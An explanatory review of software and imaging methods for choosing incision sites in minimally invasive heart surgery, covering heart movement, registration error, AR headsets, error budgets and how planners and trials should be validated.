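An incision site that was correct on the planning scan can be wrong by the time the surgeon cuts, because the patient's position and the inside of the chest have changed. Patients usually lie flat on their back for the scan, holding their breath, often with both arms above their head. For mitral surgery through the right side of the chest, the team typically props that side up and lowers the right arm. The anaesthetist stops ventilating the right lung so that it collapses. In robotic and some endoscopic operations, the team also blows carbon dioxide into the chest to make more room.

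These changes affect different layers of the body. Lowering an arm mainly slides the skin over the ribs, while collapsing a lung removes the support on one side of the heart. Tilting the patient changes the direction in which gravity pulls the organs. In one cadaver, repositioning the body moved the large blood vessels at the back of the abdomen by an average of 2 to 15 mm, depending on the position. The heart is less firmly attached than those vessels, so it probably moves at least as far.

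### How far the heart moves

The most detailed measurements come from robotic coronary bypass operations in London, Ontario. *Estimating heart movement and morphological changes during robot-assisted coronary artery bypass graft* (Linte, Cho and colleagues, 2010) tracked the hearts of four patients with an ultrasound probe in the gullet. A magnetic sensor inside the probe recorded where each image was taken, so images from different stages of the operation shared one set of coordinates. An expert marked the rings of the mitral and aortic valves on the images, and software joined the points into three-dimensional loops.

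The team took images with both lungs ventilated, again after the anaesthetist collapsed the left lung, and a third time after adding carbon dioxide at a pressure of 10 cm of water. *Estimating heart shift and morphological changes during minimally invasive cardiac interventions*, a companion paper by Linte, Carias and colleagues, breaks the movement down by direction, and the last column below uses its figures.

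| Valve and stage | Average distance moved | Length of the average movement |
|---|---|---|
| Mitral, left lung collapsed | 24.0 ± 6.6 mm | 7 mm |
| Mitral, gas added | 29.8 ± 6.8 mm | 19 mm |
| Aortic, left lung collapsed | 32.7 ± 7.2 mm | 14 mm |
| Aortic, gas added | 34.4 ± 8.7 mm | 22 mm |

The two columns differ because movements in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. If one heart moves 24 mm to the left and another moves 24 mm to the right, the average distance is 24 mm but the average movement is zero. When the left lung collapsed, the mitral valve moved 24 mm in a typical patient, but the average movement was 7 mm, so the four hearts must have moved in quite different directions, unless much of the apparent movement was measurement error.

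Some of the 24 mm average may have been measurement error. The scanner was supposed to capture each image while the heart was relaxed, but the patients' irregular heartbeats sometimes delayed the trigger, and the valves move when the heart contracts. The team had also not yet checked how consistently people marked the rings. With only four patients, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 13 to 35 mm. More than 50 patients had agreed to take part, so a larger analysis was possible.

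The figures also exclude any movement of the heart between the scan and the start of the operation, including shifts caused by the anaesthetic or the patient's position on the table. Linte and colleagues aligned the CT scan with the anaesthetised patient by assuming that the heart was in the same place in the scan as in the patient with both lungs ventilated.

A later thesis from the same group, *Estimating Target Vessel Location on Robot-Assisted CABG using Feature-based CT to US* (Cho, 2011), reports that the hearts of six bypass patients moved 14.4 mm when the left lung collapsed and 17.5 mm once gas was added. These are lengths of the average movement, so they are not comparable with the 24 mm figure. The equivalent figures for the whole heart in the first four patients are about 10 and 20 mm.

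The two sets of results disagree about which way the heart moves. After both steps, it is 18 mm to the right and 9 mm towards the back in the companion paper, but 13 mm to the left and 12 mm towards the front in Cho. Reversing the directions in one paper would make the totals roughly agree, but not the separate steps. The sum of Cho's steps also differs from his stated total by about 9 mm. A developer could not safely base a correction on either set of directions.

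The bigger problem for mitral surgery is that all these patients had the left lung collapsed, and no published study appears to have repeated the measurement on the right. Developers can't simply mirror the left-sided figures, because the heart sits left of centre and the liver lies beneath the right half of the diaphragm.

The bypass patients' hearts also kept beating and stayed full of blood, whereas the heart is stopped and empty during mitral surgery. In *Application of Augmented Reality in Robot-Assisted Mitral Valve Repair Surgery*, Peek, Hildebrandt and colleagues point out that models made before surgery do not match a stopped, empty heart. For five robotic mitral patients, they instead built their overlays from images recorded during the operation.

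Opening the chest may move the heart too. In the companion paper, two pigs' hearts moved an average of 22 mm after surgeons made a small incision between the ribs and opened the sac around the heart. Two pigs can't establish a figure for people, but their operation was more like a mini-thoracotomy than robotic bypass is.

### Matching the scan to the patient

Registration gives the software a way to convert a point on the scan into a point on the patient. In the simplest version, the team sticks several markers on the skin before the scan and finds them again on the table. If pᵢ is the position of a marker on the scan and qᵢ is its position on the table, the software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

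Σ |R pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²

It then applies the same rotation and shift to the planned incision site. This is called rigid registration because it turns and slides the whole model without bending it.

A close match at the markers does not guarantee an accurate incision site. In an example from Cho's thesis, someone marks every point 1 mm too far to one side on the first image and 2 mm too high on the second. The two sets of points still line up perfectly, so the software calculates an error of zero, but the target is off by 2.2 mm. Skin markers can produce a larger error in the same way. If lowering the arm slides all the markers 15 mm down over the ribs, they may still match the scan perfectly while the planned site is 15 mm from where it should be.

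Robotic surgery needed registration early, because a robot's arms enter through several ports that have to be positioned in relation to one another. If the ports are too close together, the arms collide outside the chest, and if the angles are poor, the instruments can't reach the target. Cannon and colleagues published a planning method for robotic bypass in 2003. *Cardio navigation* (2005) then combined port planning with registration in three dogs and two sheep, followed by a first human case.

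The team put markers on each animal's skin, took a CT scan and built a model of the heart, ribs and coronary arteries. The software ruled out areas where a port could not go and scored the remaining sites for visibility, freedom of movement and risk of collision. In the operating room, someone touched each marker with the robot's arm, and sensors in the arm's joints recorded the marker's position. The registration error was 9 to 15 mm.

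The software's first choice of ports differed from the one the team used, which *Cardio navigation* attributes to an incomplete scoring formula. After a few rounds of changes, the software reliably found three ports that let the arms move without colliding. The revised formula still needed testing on new cases. Surgeons may consider factors that they don't mention until the software gets them wrong, and the team concluded that formalising the planning would require a better understanding of how surgeons make these decisions.

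A robotic plan has to be registered twice, from the scan to the patient and from the patient to the robot. *Optimal planning of robotically assisted heart surgery* set out to measure the error at each step separately, and compared two registration methods. Separate measurements are more useful than a single total because they show which step to improve.

Skin markers can't show where the heart has moved since the CT scan. Cho's method aligns the scan with ultrasound taken during the operation, using four landmarks on the heart: the two valve rings, the opening of the left coronary artery and the tip of the left ventricle. On a plastic heart, the predicted position of the coronary artery was off by 2.6 mm.

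Cho estimated that, in four patients, the error at the place where the surgeon would attach the graft was 3.4 to 4.9 mm, depending on the stage of the operation. He had to simulate these errors because the artery is not visible on the ultrasound. The simulation used how closely the landmarks had matched to limit how far the artery could be misplaced. A close match can hide a larger error, as his example shows, so the true error may be higher. Even twice the estimate would be below the 10 to 15 mm that Cho considers acceptable for this operation.

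Marking the landmarks took an expert several minutes, and Cho did the matching after the operations. Faster segmentation might now make it practical to update a plan before the main cut.

### Marking the site on the skin

Most surgeons transfer a plan without registration software, by counting the patient's ribs and measuring along lines on the body. A 2025 guide to robotic mitral repair on CTSNet, an educational website for heart and chest surgeons, places the camera port level with the midpoint of the breastbone, halfway between lines running down from the middle of the collarbone and the front fold of the armpit. It recommends leaving about 8 cm, or one hand's width, between ports.

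Counting ribs avoids part of the problem of skin movement. If the plan specifies the fourth intercostal space and the surgeon feels for it with the patient on the table, it doesn't matter that the skin has slid. But thick fat or muscle makes the ribs hard to feel. An ultrasound probe can help, because a rib appears as a bright line with a dark shadow behind it. None of the planning studies reports how often surgeons pick the wrong space by touch or by ultrasound. A hospital could measure this cheaply by taping a piece of metal to the marked spot and taking an X-ray.

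Projecting the plan onto the body saves the surgeon from measuring. *ARport* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system called Leonardo used a laser to draw port sites on the abdomen, but it needed an even surface and could not show depth. A headset with a see-through display can show the ribs and heart as if they were inside the patient.

Skaltsiotis, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Holography Supported Minimally Invasive Cardiac Surgery*, used a headset in three heart operations in Singapore, lining up the hologram with landmarks such as the collarbone and the lower tip of the breastbone. They report that the hologram helped them achieve optimal exposure in all three patients, but they did not measure how well it was aligned or what the exposure would have been without it. Han and colleagues describe a later headset system for robotic mitral surgery that also had to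 be aligned by hand, which interrupted the operation and left the accuracy of the port sites uncertain.

ARport aligns the CT model with the patient automatically. The headset's cameras and depth sensor map the scene, and the user clicks on the patient's body a few times so that an AI model can separate it from the background. The software then fits the surface of the CT model to the mapped surface of the body. Han and colleagues tested this on a full-size printed human figure, using port layouts for kidney, bladder and womb operations.

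The average error was 6.0 mm at the navel and 8.1 mm at the nipples, where the maximum was 11.8 mm. The nipple figure is more relevant to heart surgery because surgeons often make a right mini-thoracotomy just beside the nipple. The average error rose to 17.8 mm at the toes, which were far from the surface the headset had used for the match.

Much of the error comes from the depth sensor, whose accuracy depends on where the wearer stands. In a separate test on a checkerboard, the sensor was off by 4.3 mm on average when the wearer stood within a metre and looked almost straight at the board. Beyond 1.5 m, the error was around 20 mm. A surgeon who steps back to see the whole chest would therefore get a worse alignment.

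The software could also miss a small roll around the body's long axis, because it matched mainly the abdomen, which is roughly a cylinder and looks much the same after such a roll. On a chest with a radius of 150 mm, an undetected roll of 3° would move the mark about 8 mm around the body. Most of that shift would run along the intercostal space, so it would do less harm than an equal shift toward the head or feet.

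Han and colleagues calculated all these errors from coordinates, without having anyone wear the headset and mark a spot. The results therefore leave out any mistake a person makes in judging where the hologram touches the skin. The printed figure was also rigid, whereas a patient has soft skin and surgical drapes over much of the body.

| Method | Tested on | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm touching skin markers | Five animals, then one patient | 9–15 mm |
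| Headset, aligned by hand | Three heart patients | Not measured |
| Headset, aligned automatically | Rigid printed figure | 6.0 mm at navel, 8.1 mm at nipples |
| Ultrasound in the gullet matched to CT | Four heart patients | 3.4–4.9 mm, simulated |

X-rays taken during surgery may locate the bones much more precisely. *New AI technique could make minimally invasive surgeries safer and more precise* (Zewe, 2026) describes xvr, a system that matches X-rays to the patient's earlier CT or MRI scan. It generates thousands of artificial X-rays from the scan, adapts its AI model to that patient in about five minutes, and finds the match within seconds, with an error of less than a millimetre. Its developers intend it for fields such as orthopaedics and neurosurgery. If it worked as well on ribs, it could nearly eliminate the error in locating the chest wall, but the heart behind it would still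 have moved since the scan.

The surgeon can check for that movement by looking inside before making the main cut. After collapsing the lung, the team inserts a camera through a hole of about a centimetre to view the diaphragm and the heart. The surgeon can then press on the chest at the planned site, or pass a fine needle through it, and see on the screen where it enters. If the needle comes in level with the diaphragm, the surgeon can move up a rib space, leaving only one small puncture behind. The planning studies report no accuracy figure for this check, and it takes place before the heart-lung machine empties the heart. However, it tests the site on the patient's own anatomy and doesn't depend on the scan, the software or the registration.

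### Adding up the errors

A rough calculation shows how much these errors matter together. In a patient whose valve lies 120 mm deep, the Rennes system's average error in the tilt of the valve moves the recommended site by about 24 mm. The movement of the heart adds 24 mm, the error in the valve's position 3 mm and registration 12 mm, which is the middle of the range in *Cardio navigation*. If the errors are independent, so that the size and direction of one reveal nothing about the others, they partly cancel out and combine as

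√(24² + 24² + 3² + 12²) ≈ 36 mm

If they all happened to point the same way, they would add up to 63 mm.

If the error has no preferred direction, the up-or-down part of a 36 mm error is typically about 25 mm, more than the 22 mm between neighbouring ribs. A planning system with these errors would often recommend the wrong intercostal space, even if every step worked as well as it did in the published tests.

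The estimate is crude because it combines results from mitral patients, bypass patients and animals. It also assumes that the heart moves entirely across the surgeon's line of sight. If the heart is equally likely to move in any direction, some of the movement only moves the valve closer or further away, and the total drops to about 33 mm.

Experience also suggests that surgeons can cope with a lot of error. The Maastricht surgeons chose their incision sites from CT scans, so they faced the same movement of the heart, yet they rarely converted because of a poor view. They may have corrected the site by eye, or a site one rib space away may often be good enough.

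The calculation is more useful for deciding what to improve:

| Improvement | Combined error |
|---|---|
| None | 36 mm |
| Halve the registration error, to 6 mm | 35 mm |
| Halve the error from the valve's tilt, to 12 mm | 30 mm |
| Measure the heart's movement with ultrasound, leaving 5 mm | 27 mm |
| Halve the tilt error and measure the movement | 18 mm |

A better headset would hardly help until developers had reduced the two largest errors, which account for most of the total error.

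The calculation treats the heart's movement as random, but part of it should be in the same direction in most patients. For example, gas pumped into the left side of the chest should push the heart to the right, and both sets of measurements from Ontario show that it did. A planning system could shift its target to allow for the predictable part of the movement.

Correcting for the average movement would achieve little with the present data. If Linte and colleagues had subtracted it from each patient's result, the typical error for the mitral valve would have dropped from about 25 to 24 mm after the lung collapsed, and from about 30 to 24 mm with gas added. This test is generous because the average came from the same four patients it was used to correct. A correction in the wrong direction would add to the error. If the software shifted its target 14 mm to the right and the heart moved 14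 mm to the left, the heart would end up 28 mm from the target.

Cho suggests predicting the movement from earlier patients of the same sex with a similar weight and rib cage. This might work better than a single average, but it would need data from far more than six patients. Measuring the movement in each patient with ultrasound avoids having to predict it, and heart surgery teams often already have a probe in the gullet.

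As with an error in the valve's tilt, movement up or down matters most, because it can put the heart behind a different rib space. For an incision in the side of the chest, movement to the left or right mostly changes the depth. In the companion paper, the mitral valve had moved an average of 18 mm to the right by the end of both steps, but only 1 mm down. If individual patients on the table for mitral surgery followed that pattern, using 24 mm in the calculation would overestimate the risk of entering the wrong space. But large movements up in some patients and down in others could also cancel out in the average, and the paper doesn't give individual results.

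The calculation also leaves out rotation of the heart. When the left lung collapsed, the aortic valve moved on average about 10 mm further back than the mitral valve. The centres of the two valves are about 33 mm apart, so a heart that kept its shape would have to turn by at least 17° to produce that difference. Unless it turned exactly around the mitral valve's axis, the valve plane would tilt. A full 17° of tilt would move the ideal site by another 37 mm and bring the combined error to more than 50 mm.

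This inference rests on four patients and points marked by hand, so it may be badly off. Linte and colleagues could check it, because their software had already calculated which way each valve ring faced. But they report only the angle between the two rings, and even that is unclear. The companion paper gives 46° after the lung collapsed and 75° after the gas, but the second reading does not fit the shorter paper's overall figure of 46.1° ± 4.7°.

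## Testing whether the system works

The combined error of about 36 mm comes from adding up errors from separate studies, some in animals. No published study appears to have followed one planning system from scan to cut and measured how far its recommended site was from a good one. Developers can work towards that measurement through a series of tests. Most need only scans and records, so they can expose a bad system before it affects a patient.

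| Test | What the tester does | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled scans | Compares the software's ribs, valve and measurements with an expert's | Whether the recommended site is good |
| Accuracy of the recommended site | Compares the site with one that an expert chose on the same scan | Whether the expert chose well |
| Agreement with several surgeons | Compares the software with surgeons who haven't seen its answer, and the surgeons with one another | Whether a habit they all share is right |
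| Comparison with past operations | Checks whether exposure was worse when the surgeon's site differed from the recommended one | What the surgeon would have seen from the recommended site |
| External validation | Repeats the earlier tests at hospitals that supplied no training data | Whether the system will work at the next hospital |
| Silent trial | Runs the system on every new patient and hides the output | How surgeons respond to the advice |
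| Prospective trial | Compares patients whose surgeons saw the recommendation with patients whose surgeons did not | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

When testers compare recommended sites, they should report the average and worst-case errors in both millimetres and rib spaces.

### How far the published planners have got

| Planner | Tested on | Furthest test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
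| *Cardio navigation* | Five animals, one patient | Use during operations | The ports the team chose |
| Nearest-space algorithm for the aortic valve | 20 patients | Accuracy on labelled scans | Marking by hand, with a second observer |
| Ruggieri and colleagues | 50 patients | Accuracy on labelled scans | Two surgeons who reviewed the output |
| Li and colleagues | 30 patients | Accuracy of the recommended route | One expert |
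| Elattar and colleagues, extended in *Minimal invasive aortic valve replacement* | 14 patients, then 100 | Comparison with past operations | Operating times; in the first 14, also a difficulty score |
| *Patient-specific access planning in minimally invasive mitral valve surgery* | 14 patients | None (demonstration) | Nothing |
| RT-PLAN, in *A Decision-Support Informatics Platform for Minimally Invasive Aortic Valve Replacement* | 25 patients | Accuracy of the recommended route | One surgeon's measurements |
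| *Pre-operative planning of minimally invasive mitral valve surgery using deep-learning* | 66 public scans, 28 patients | Accuracy on labelled scans | Public labels and one surgeon's marks |
| Hu's ray-casting planner | One described patient | None (simulation) | Nothing |

None of these planners appears to have had its recommended incision sites externally validated, or to have been tested in a silent or prospective trial. The Amsterdam tool of Elattar and colleagues got furthest, but its study compared measurements with operating times and did not test a recommendation.

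The list is probably incomplete for robotic surgery. *Pre-Surgical Planner for Robot-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery* (2025), a paper on eye surgery, cites at least three papers about placing ports for robotic heart surgery, including the one by Cannon and colleagues.

### Simple rules the software has to beat

A planner can look accurate just because most patients need the same space. If surgeons use the fourth space in eight patients out of twelve, software that always answers "fourth" agrees with them 67% of the time without looking at the scan. Testers can correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

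kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1. The software that always answers "fourth" scores 0, because its agreement is exactly what chance predicts.

Some surgeons plan the incision without CT. *Aortic Valve Replacement Via Right Anterior Mini-Thoracotomy* describes a team that divides the line from the right collarbone to the lower edge of the ribs into four equal parts and cuts in the middle of the second part. This method requires a ruler and takes a few seconds. The team considers CT useful only early in a surgeon's learning curve, mainly to avoid very deep, left-sided or heavily calcified aortas and to find the right place to enter. An AI planner for this operation should have to outperform the ruler method on the same patients.

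In the neighbouring field of predicting death after heart surgery, researchers have compared machine learning with logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* cites a meta-analysis in which machine learning was not significantly better.

### Why the surgeon's choice is a weak reference standard

Hospitals often record which intercostal space the surgeon used, so a developer can easily count how often the planner picks the same one. But if the surgeon chose badly, repeating the mistake raises the planner's score, and recommending a better space lowers it.

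Agreement with surgeons' choices can also be circular. In *Rapid-Deployment Versus Sutured Aortic Valve Replacement Through Right Anterior Thoracotomy*, a series of 192 patients, the team used each patient's CT scan to choose the space between the ribs that was level with the middle of the aortic valve and the start of the aorta, unless calcified cartilage or a steep angle ruled it out. They confirmed the choice before entering the chest, using ultrasound and a light shone through the chest wall. Software that picks the space level with the valve would agree with most of these records because it follows nearly the same rule. Its high score would show that it had applied the rule, but would not be evidence that the rule gives a good view.

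Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. The surgeons in that series used only the second and third spaces, as did the team with the ruler, but the nearest-space algorithm found that the fourth space was closest in 12 of its 20 patients. Differences between the patients could explain some of this, and the algorithm's developers were considering several kinds of small incision. But surgeons reach the aortic valve by opening the aorta above it and looking down, so a higher space may well give a better view than the nearest one, though the records alone can't show whether it does.

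Records of past operations can't settle whether the planner chooses better than the surgeon, because each patient has an outcome only for the rib space the surgeon used. Suppose the planner picks the same space as the surgeon in 80 of 100 past operations, and exposure was good in 90% of those 80 but in only 60% of the other 20. The planner's choice might have improved exposure for some of those 20 patients. They may equally have had chests in which every space gives a poor view, and the choices differed because no space was clearly best.

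### Learning about the spaces nobody used

Several surgeons can each mark the best site on the same scans, and every other space they would accept, without seeing the software's answer, each other's answers or the space used in the operation. The differences between their answers give the tester a scale for the software's errors. A planner that is 20 mm from each surgeon's site is doing about as well as a person if surgeons from different hospitals typically place their sites 20 mm apart, but worse if they typically place them 5 mm apart.

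The Rennes study has no such scale because only one surgeon marked the valves. *Pre-operative planning of minimally invasive mitral valve surgery using deep-learning* nevertheless describes its software as approaching the reliability of expert annotation. The paper also counts consistency across repeated analyses as an advantage, but a network will normally give the same answer each time it analyses the same scan, even if that answer is wrong.

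Developers could use operative video to test a planner. Jung and colleagues graded exposure on videos of 263 mitral operations, and developers could run their software on the scans from a similar series. The graders should not know which site the software recommended. Testers would then check whether exposure was worse the farther the actual cut was from the recommended site, after adjusting for body size and diaphragm height. Difficult anatomy could still explain some of the pattern.

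A more direct test is to compare a simulated view with the video of the operation. The tool built by Ruggieri and colleagues simulates the surgeon's view and lets the user change the length of the skin cut and how far the retractor spreads the opening, so a tester could match the simulated cut to the one the surgeon made. If the software can't reproduce the view from the space the surgeon used, its predictions for the other spaces deserve little trust. A close match would make those predictions more believable, although nobody has observed the views from the other spaces.

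Occasionally a surgeon sees the target from two intercostal spaces in the same patient. *Aortic Valve Replacement Via Right Anterior Mini-Thoracotomy* notes that when the view is poor, the surgeon can easily switch to another space through the same skin incision. A short recording before and after each switch would allow a comparison that ordinary records do not. The initial choice would have failed in all of these patients, so the recordings would provide little evidence about typical anatomy.

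A team can compare the third, fourth and fifth rib spaces in a cadaver by opening all three, asking surgeons to place stitches through each in random order, and recording the time taken and how much of the valve's ring is visible. Each body serves as its own control, so ten bodies would give ten direct comparisons. A cadaver's heart is empty and still, as it is during mitral surgery, but preserved tissue is stiffer than living tissue, and opening one space may loosen the chest wall around the next. Printed chests avoid that problem, but their rigid hearts don't sag or collapse into the field of view.

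### The 12 patients with printed models

*Desktop 3D printed anatomic models for minimally invasive direct coronary artery bypass* is the heart study that comes closest to naming a rib space before the operation and checking it afterwards. It covers all 12 patients who had a small-incision bypass to the artery on the front of the heart at the University of Cincinnati between March and July 2020. One surgeon operated on all of them.

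The team scanned each patient with their arms at their sides, to match the operating table, and printed a half-size model from the scan. The model included the breastbone, the first six left ribs, the heart, the donor artery and the target artery, plus a marker for the left nipple. In all 12 patients, the rib space that the surgeon and an imaging specialist chose from the model matched the best one recorded in the operating room.

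The test was not independent, because the same surgeon helped choose the space, made the cut and judged the result. The paper does not describe anyone opening a second space for comparison. There would have been a mismatch only if the surgeon had found the view poor enough to overrule the plan.

The team had recorded the best space according to CT alone, and that matched in all 12 patients too, so the printed model added nothing measurable to the choice of space. The fourth space was best in eight patients and the fifth in the other four.

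One of the 12 successes ended in a sternotomy. In that patient, the target artery was 11.8 cm from the midline of the breastbone, compared with an average of 6.5 cm for the group, and the surgeon had to lengthen the donor artery with a piece of vein. According to the results section, the conversion was due to findings unrelated to the model, but according to the discussion, the long distance had predicted it. Both can be true, because the space may have been the best one available. But a test that scores only the space counts this operation as a success. If the planner had also reported the distance, which was 11.4 to 11.6 cm on CT, it could have warned the surgeon that the bypass might not be possible through a small incision.

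CT measurements of this distance differed significantly from those made on the model and in the operating room only when they were made on flat horizontal slices, where they averaged 5.9 cm. The abstract reports the difference without this qualification. When the team measured the same scans along the three-dimensional path, the average was 6.4 cm, the same as on the models and close to the 6.5 cm in the operating room. Software that measures in three dimensions should therefore be as accurate as a ruler held against a printed model.

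The surgeon estimated that each model had saved either 30 or 50 minutes, an average of 40. The team had planned a control group but dropped it because the models seemed so useful, so there were no operations without a model for comparison. The surgeon also agreed strongly that the models had altered or refined the plan, rating this 4.7 out of 5 on average. Because CT pointed to the same space every time, the changes presumably concerned something else, such as where along the space to cut.

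Even if the 12 matches are taken at face value, they leave room for frequent failures. If a method fails in a share p of patients, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Patients without a failure | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

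The figure for 20 patients applies to the nearest-space algorithm, which detected the intercostal spaces correctly in every test scan. To claim that a planner picks an unacceptable space in fewer than one patient in 20, a developer needs at least 59 consecutive successes, or a larger sample if there are any failures.

### New hospitals and silent trials

External validation is demanding only if the new hospital does things differently, and scanning practices vary considerably. The Cincinnati team asked patients to take a shallow breath. In the Amsterdam series, slices ranged from 0.45 to 3 mm thick. Barthelemy and colleagues scanned patients with their arms down, while the Rennes patients had theirs up or down. *Morphometric Measurements Prior to Totally Endoscopic Mitral Valve Repair* describes scans from the middle of the skull to the top of the thigh. Software that counts ribs from the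 top should do better on these long scans than on scans of the heart alone, so testing should include both.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* argues that each hospital also needs to test a model on its own patients, because referral patterns, operative strategies and data quality differ so much between heart surgery programmes. For an incision planner, differences in surgeons' equipment matter too, because an incision site that works with a long-shafted instrument and a camera may be useless to a surgeon who looks directly through the cut.

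In a silent trial, the hospital runs the system on every new patient in the time available before surgery. Staff store the recommendation where the surgeon can't see it, then record which intercostal space the surgeon used, the exposure and any extension of the cut. This is the cheapest way to test the system on ordinary scans, including those a researcher would have discarded.

Testers should report the share of all patients for whom the planner gives a correct answer, because a test can discard many scans. The Amsterdam tool marked the incision at the joint between the upper two parts of the breastbone, but 10 of the 100 scans did not include that joint. The researchers reported angles and distances for the other 90. They could measure the valve's ring in only 45 patients, because the rest had no suitable contrast scan. If a planner can process 90% of scans and is right in 95% of those,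 it gives a correct answer for only about 86% of patients.

If a silent trial of 300 patients found a failure rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. The trial would also show how often the planner and the surgeon disagree, which largely determines how big a later trial has to be.

### Flags for failed segmentations

A planner would be much safer if it could detect when its segmentation was wrong. One common approach is to train several copies of a network on different portions of the data and run them all on each new scan. If their outlines differ by more than a set amount, the software flags the scan for a person to check; otherwise it continues.

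Checking whether the copies agree catches errors that differ from copy to copy, like the rib errors in the comparison by Giebeler and colleagues, but misses errors that all the copies share. If none of them was trained on examples with an extra rib above the first, they may all number it as rib one and therefore agree.

Comparing outlines is also indirect, because a small difference between them can tilt the valve plane. The software could instead calculate the incision site from each copy's output and flag cases where the sites fall in different spaces between the ribs. This would catch small disagreements that change the incision and ignore harmless ones.

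No one appears to have tested such a flag in any of the published incision planners. The difficulty warning in the tool by Ruggieri and colleagues depends on the segmentation, so it could be false or missing if the software outlined the aorta wrongly. The Rennes paper describes no automatic way to identify the scans on which its system did worse.

A flag needs testing like any other part of the system. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans have a serious error, and the flag catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the good scans. Staff would review 135 scans to find 40 errors. The remaining 865 scans would contain 10 errors, so the risk of a serious error would be 1.2% in an unflagged scan, compared with 5% across all scans. Whether this reduction is worth 135 reviews depends on how long each one takes.

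Real failures are scarce, which makes the catch rate hard to measure. To show that a flag catches at least 90% of errors, a tester needs to see it catch 29 in a row. If the system fails on 5% of scans, finding 29 errors takes about 580 scans. The tester can speed this up by damaging good scans on purpose, for example by cropping off the top ribs, adding metal streaks or applying the wrong brightness scale. These artificial failures help find weaknesses, but the flag may catch real failures at a different rate.

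### Does three-dimensional planning change outcomes?

No randomised trial of incision planning for heart surgery appears to exist. In most of the available studies, surgeons looked at three-dimensional images and chose the incision site themselves. Other differences between the patients could explain the studies' results.

Heuts, Maessen and Sardari Nia (2016), in *Preoperative planning of left-sided valve surgery with 3D computed tomography reconstruction models*, reviewed 39 patients referred to one surgeon for small-incision valve surgery. After planning, 28 had small-incision surgery and 11 had a conventional operation. One of the 28 needed conversion because of bleeding, and none died. Two of the five patients who had conventional mitral surgery died.

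These results can't show that planning made the small-incision operations safer. The team used the scans to move patients with calcified, narrow or winding arteries to conventional surgery, so the 28 who remained were probably already healthier. For the same reason, the two deaths are not evidence against sternotomy. The study also had no comparison group whose surgeons planned without the reconstructions. Patients were excluded because of their blood vessels and calcium, so even a clear benefit would have come from patient selection and would have little bearing on the choice of rib space. The group's later review, *Planning minimally invasive mitral valve surgery*, cautiously describes the benefit as something that careful selection and planning could achieve.

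Martella and colleagues compared 100 consecutive patients whose incisions they had placed using CT with the 50 patients they had operated on just before. But the team had done at least 50 more operations by the time it started planning with CT, so experience alone could explain an improvement.

The best evidence comes from lung surgery. *Impact of patient-specific three-dimensional reconstruction on surgical planning and perioperative outcomes*, a randomised trial published in 2026, compared planning on three-dimensional reconstructions with planning on ordinary CT slices in early lung cancer. Unexpected events, such as injuring a vessel or dividing the wrong one, occurred in 5 of 72 patients in the reconstruction group and 22 of 72 in the CT-slice group. Because patients were assigned at random, differences in their health are unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the surgeons necessarily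 knew which images they had planned with, and if they also decided which events counted as unexpected, that knowledge could have exaggerated the difference.

The key phase of the operation took 76 minutes with the reconstructions and 96 without, but the total time was almost the same (166 and 168 minutes). The total time varied so much between patients that the trial could not rule out a saving of up to about 18 minutes. A trial of incision planning could likewise miss a real effect if it measured only total time.

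*Three-Dimensional Reconstruction and Virtual Simulation of Patient-Specific Anatomy for Procedural Planning* pooled ten studies with a total of 1,424 patients who had one segment of a lung removed. The odds of a complication were about half as high with three-dimensional planning (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.74). In complex cases, it shortened the operation by about 11 minutes.

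These results are hard to apply to incision planning. A lung surgeon uses the model to identify which branching vessels to cut, and it stays useful throughout the operation. A heart surgeon would use an incision planner for a single decision at the start, and the target moves before the surgeon reaches it.

### How many patients a trial needs

Conversion is the outcome that most obviously matters, but it is rare. Suppose a planner halves the conversion rate from 2% to 1%. The number of patients needed in each group is

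n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is about 2,300 patients per group.

Halving the conversion rate is optimistic. Across the series that named a cause, surgeons attributed only about 9% of conversions to poor exposure or restricted access. If a planner prevented all of those and no others, it would lower the rate from 2% to 1.82%, and a trial would need about 91,000 patients per group to detect the difference, far more than the 6,884 in Kofler's registry study. A trial that uses conversion to prove the benefit of a better incision site is therefore not feasible, but every trial should still count conversions in case the system increases them.

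| Outcome | Change to detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Any conversion | 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| Any conversion, if the planner prevents only those caused by poor exposure | 2% to 1.82% | 91,000 |
| Poor view of the mitral valve | 23% to 11.5% | 170 |
| Poor view of the mitral valve | 23% to 17% | 700 |
| Cross-clamp time in aortic surgery | 5 minutes | 280 |

In Maastricht, 23% of patients had poor or very poor exposure. A few hospitals working together could run a trial with exposure as its main outcome. The exposure grade also closely reflects what a planner is supposed to change, and a reviewer who doesn't know how the team planned the operation can assign it from video. But the Maastricht surgeons had already used three-dimensional CT to choose their sites, so choosing better sites may not halve the 23% figure. Better exposure also may not improve patients' health, since the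 Maastricht results left that link uncertain.

Clamp time is easier to collect because hospitals already record it, but it depends on many things besides the incision. In the 100 patients of *Minimal invasive aortic valve replacement*, it averaged 63 minutes. Valves that need no stitches shortened it by about 26 minutes, and each 100 mm³ of calcium added about one minute. After adjusting for age and valve type, the team found that the data were compatible with anything from a 4-minute decrease to a 2.4-minute increase for every 10° of extra access angle. If that holds generally, a planner that improved the angle by 10° would save at most 2 or 3 minutes, and detecting a saving of 2.4 minutes would take about 1,200 patients per group.

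A trial can reduce the noise in clamp times by assigning patients to groups separately within each valve type. Valve type accounts for roughly 38% of the variation in the Amsterdam clamp times, so the trial would need about 170 patients per group instead of 280 to detect a 5-minute difference. The conclusion about access angle applies only to mini-sternotomy, and results may differ for mitral valve surgery.

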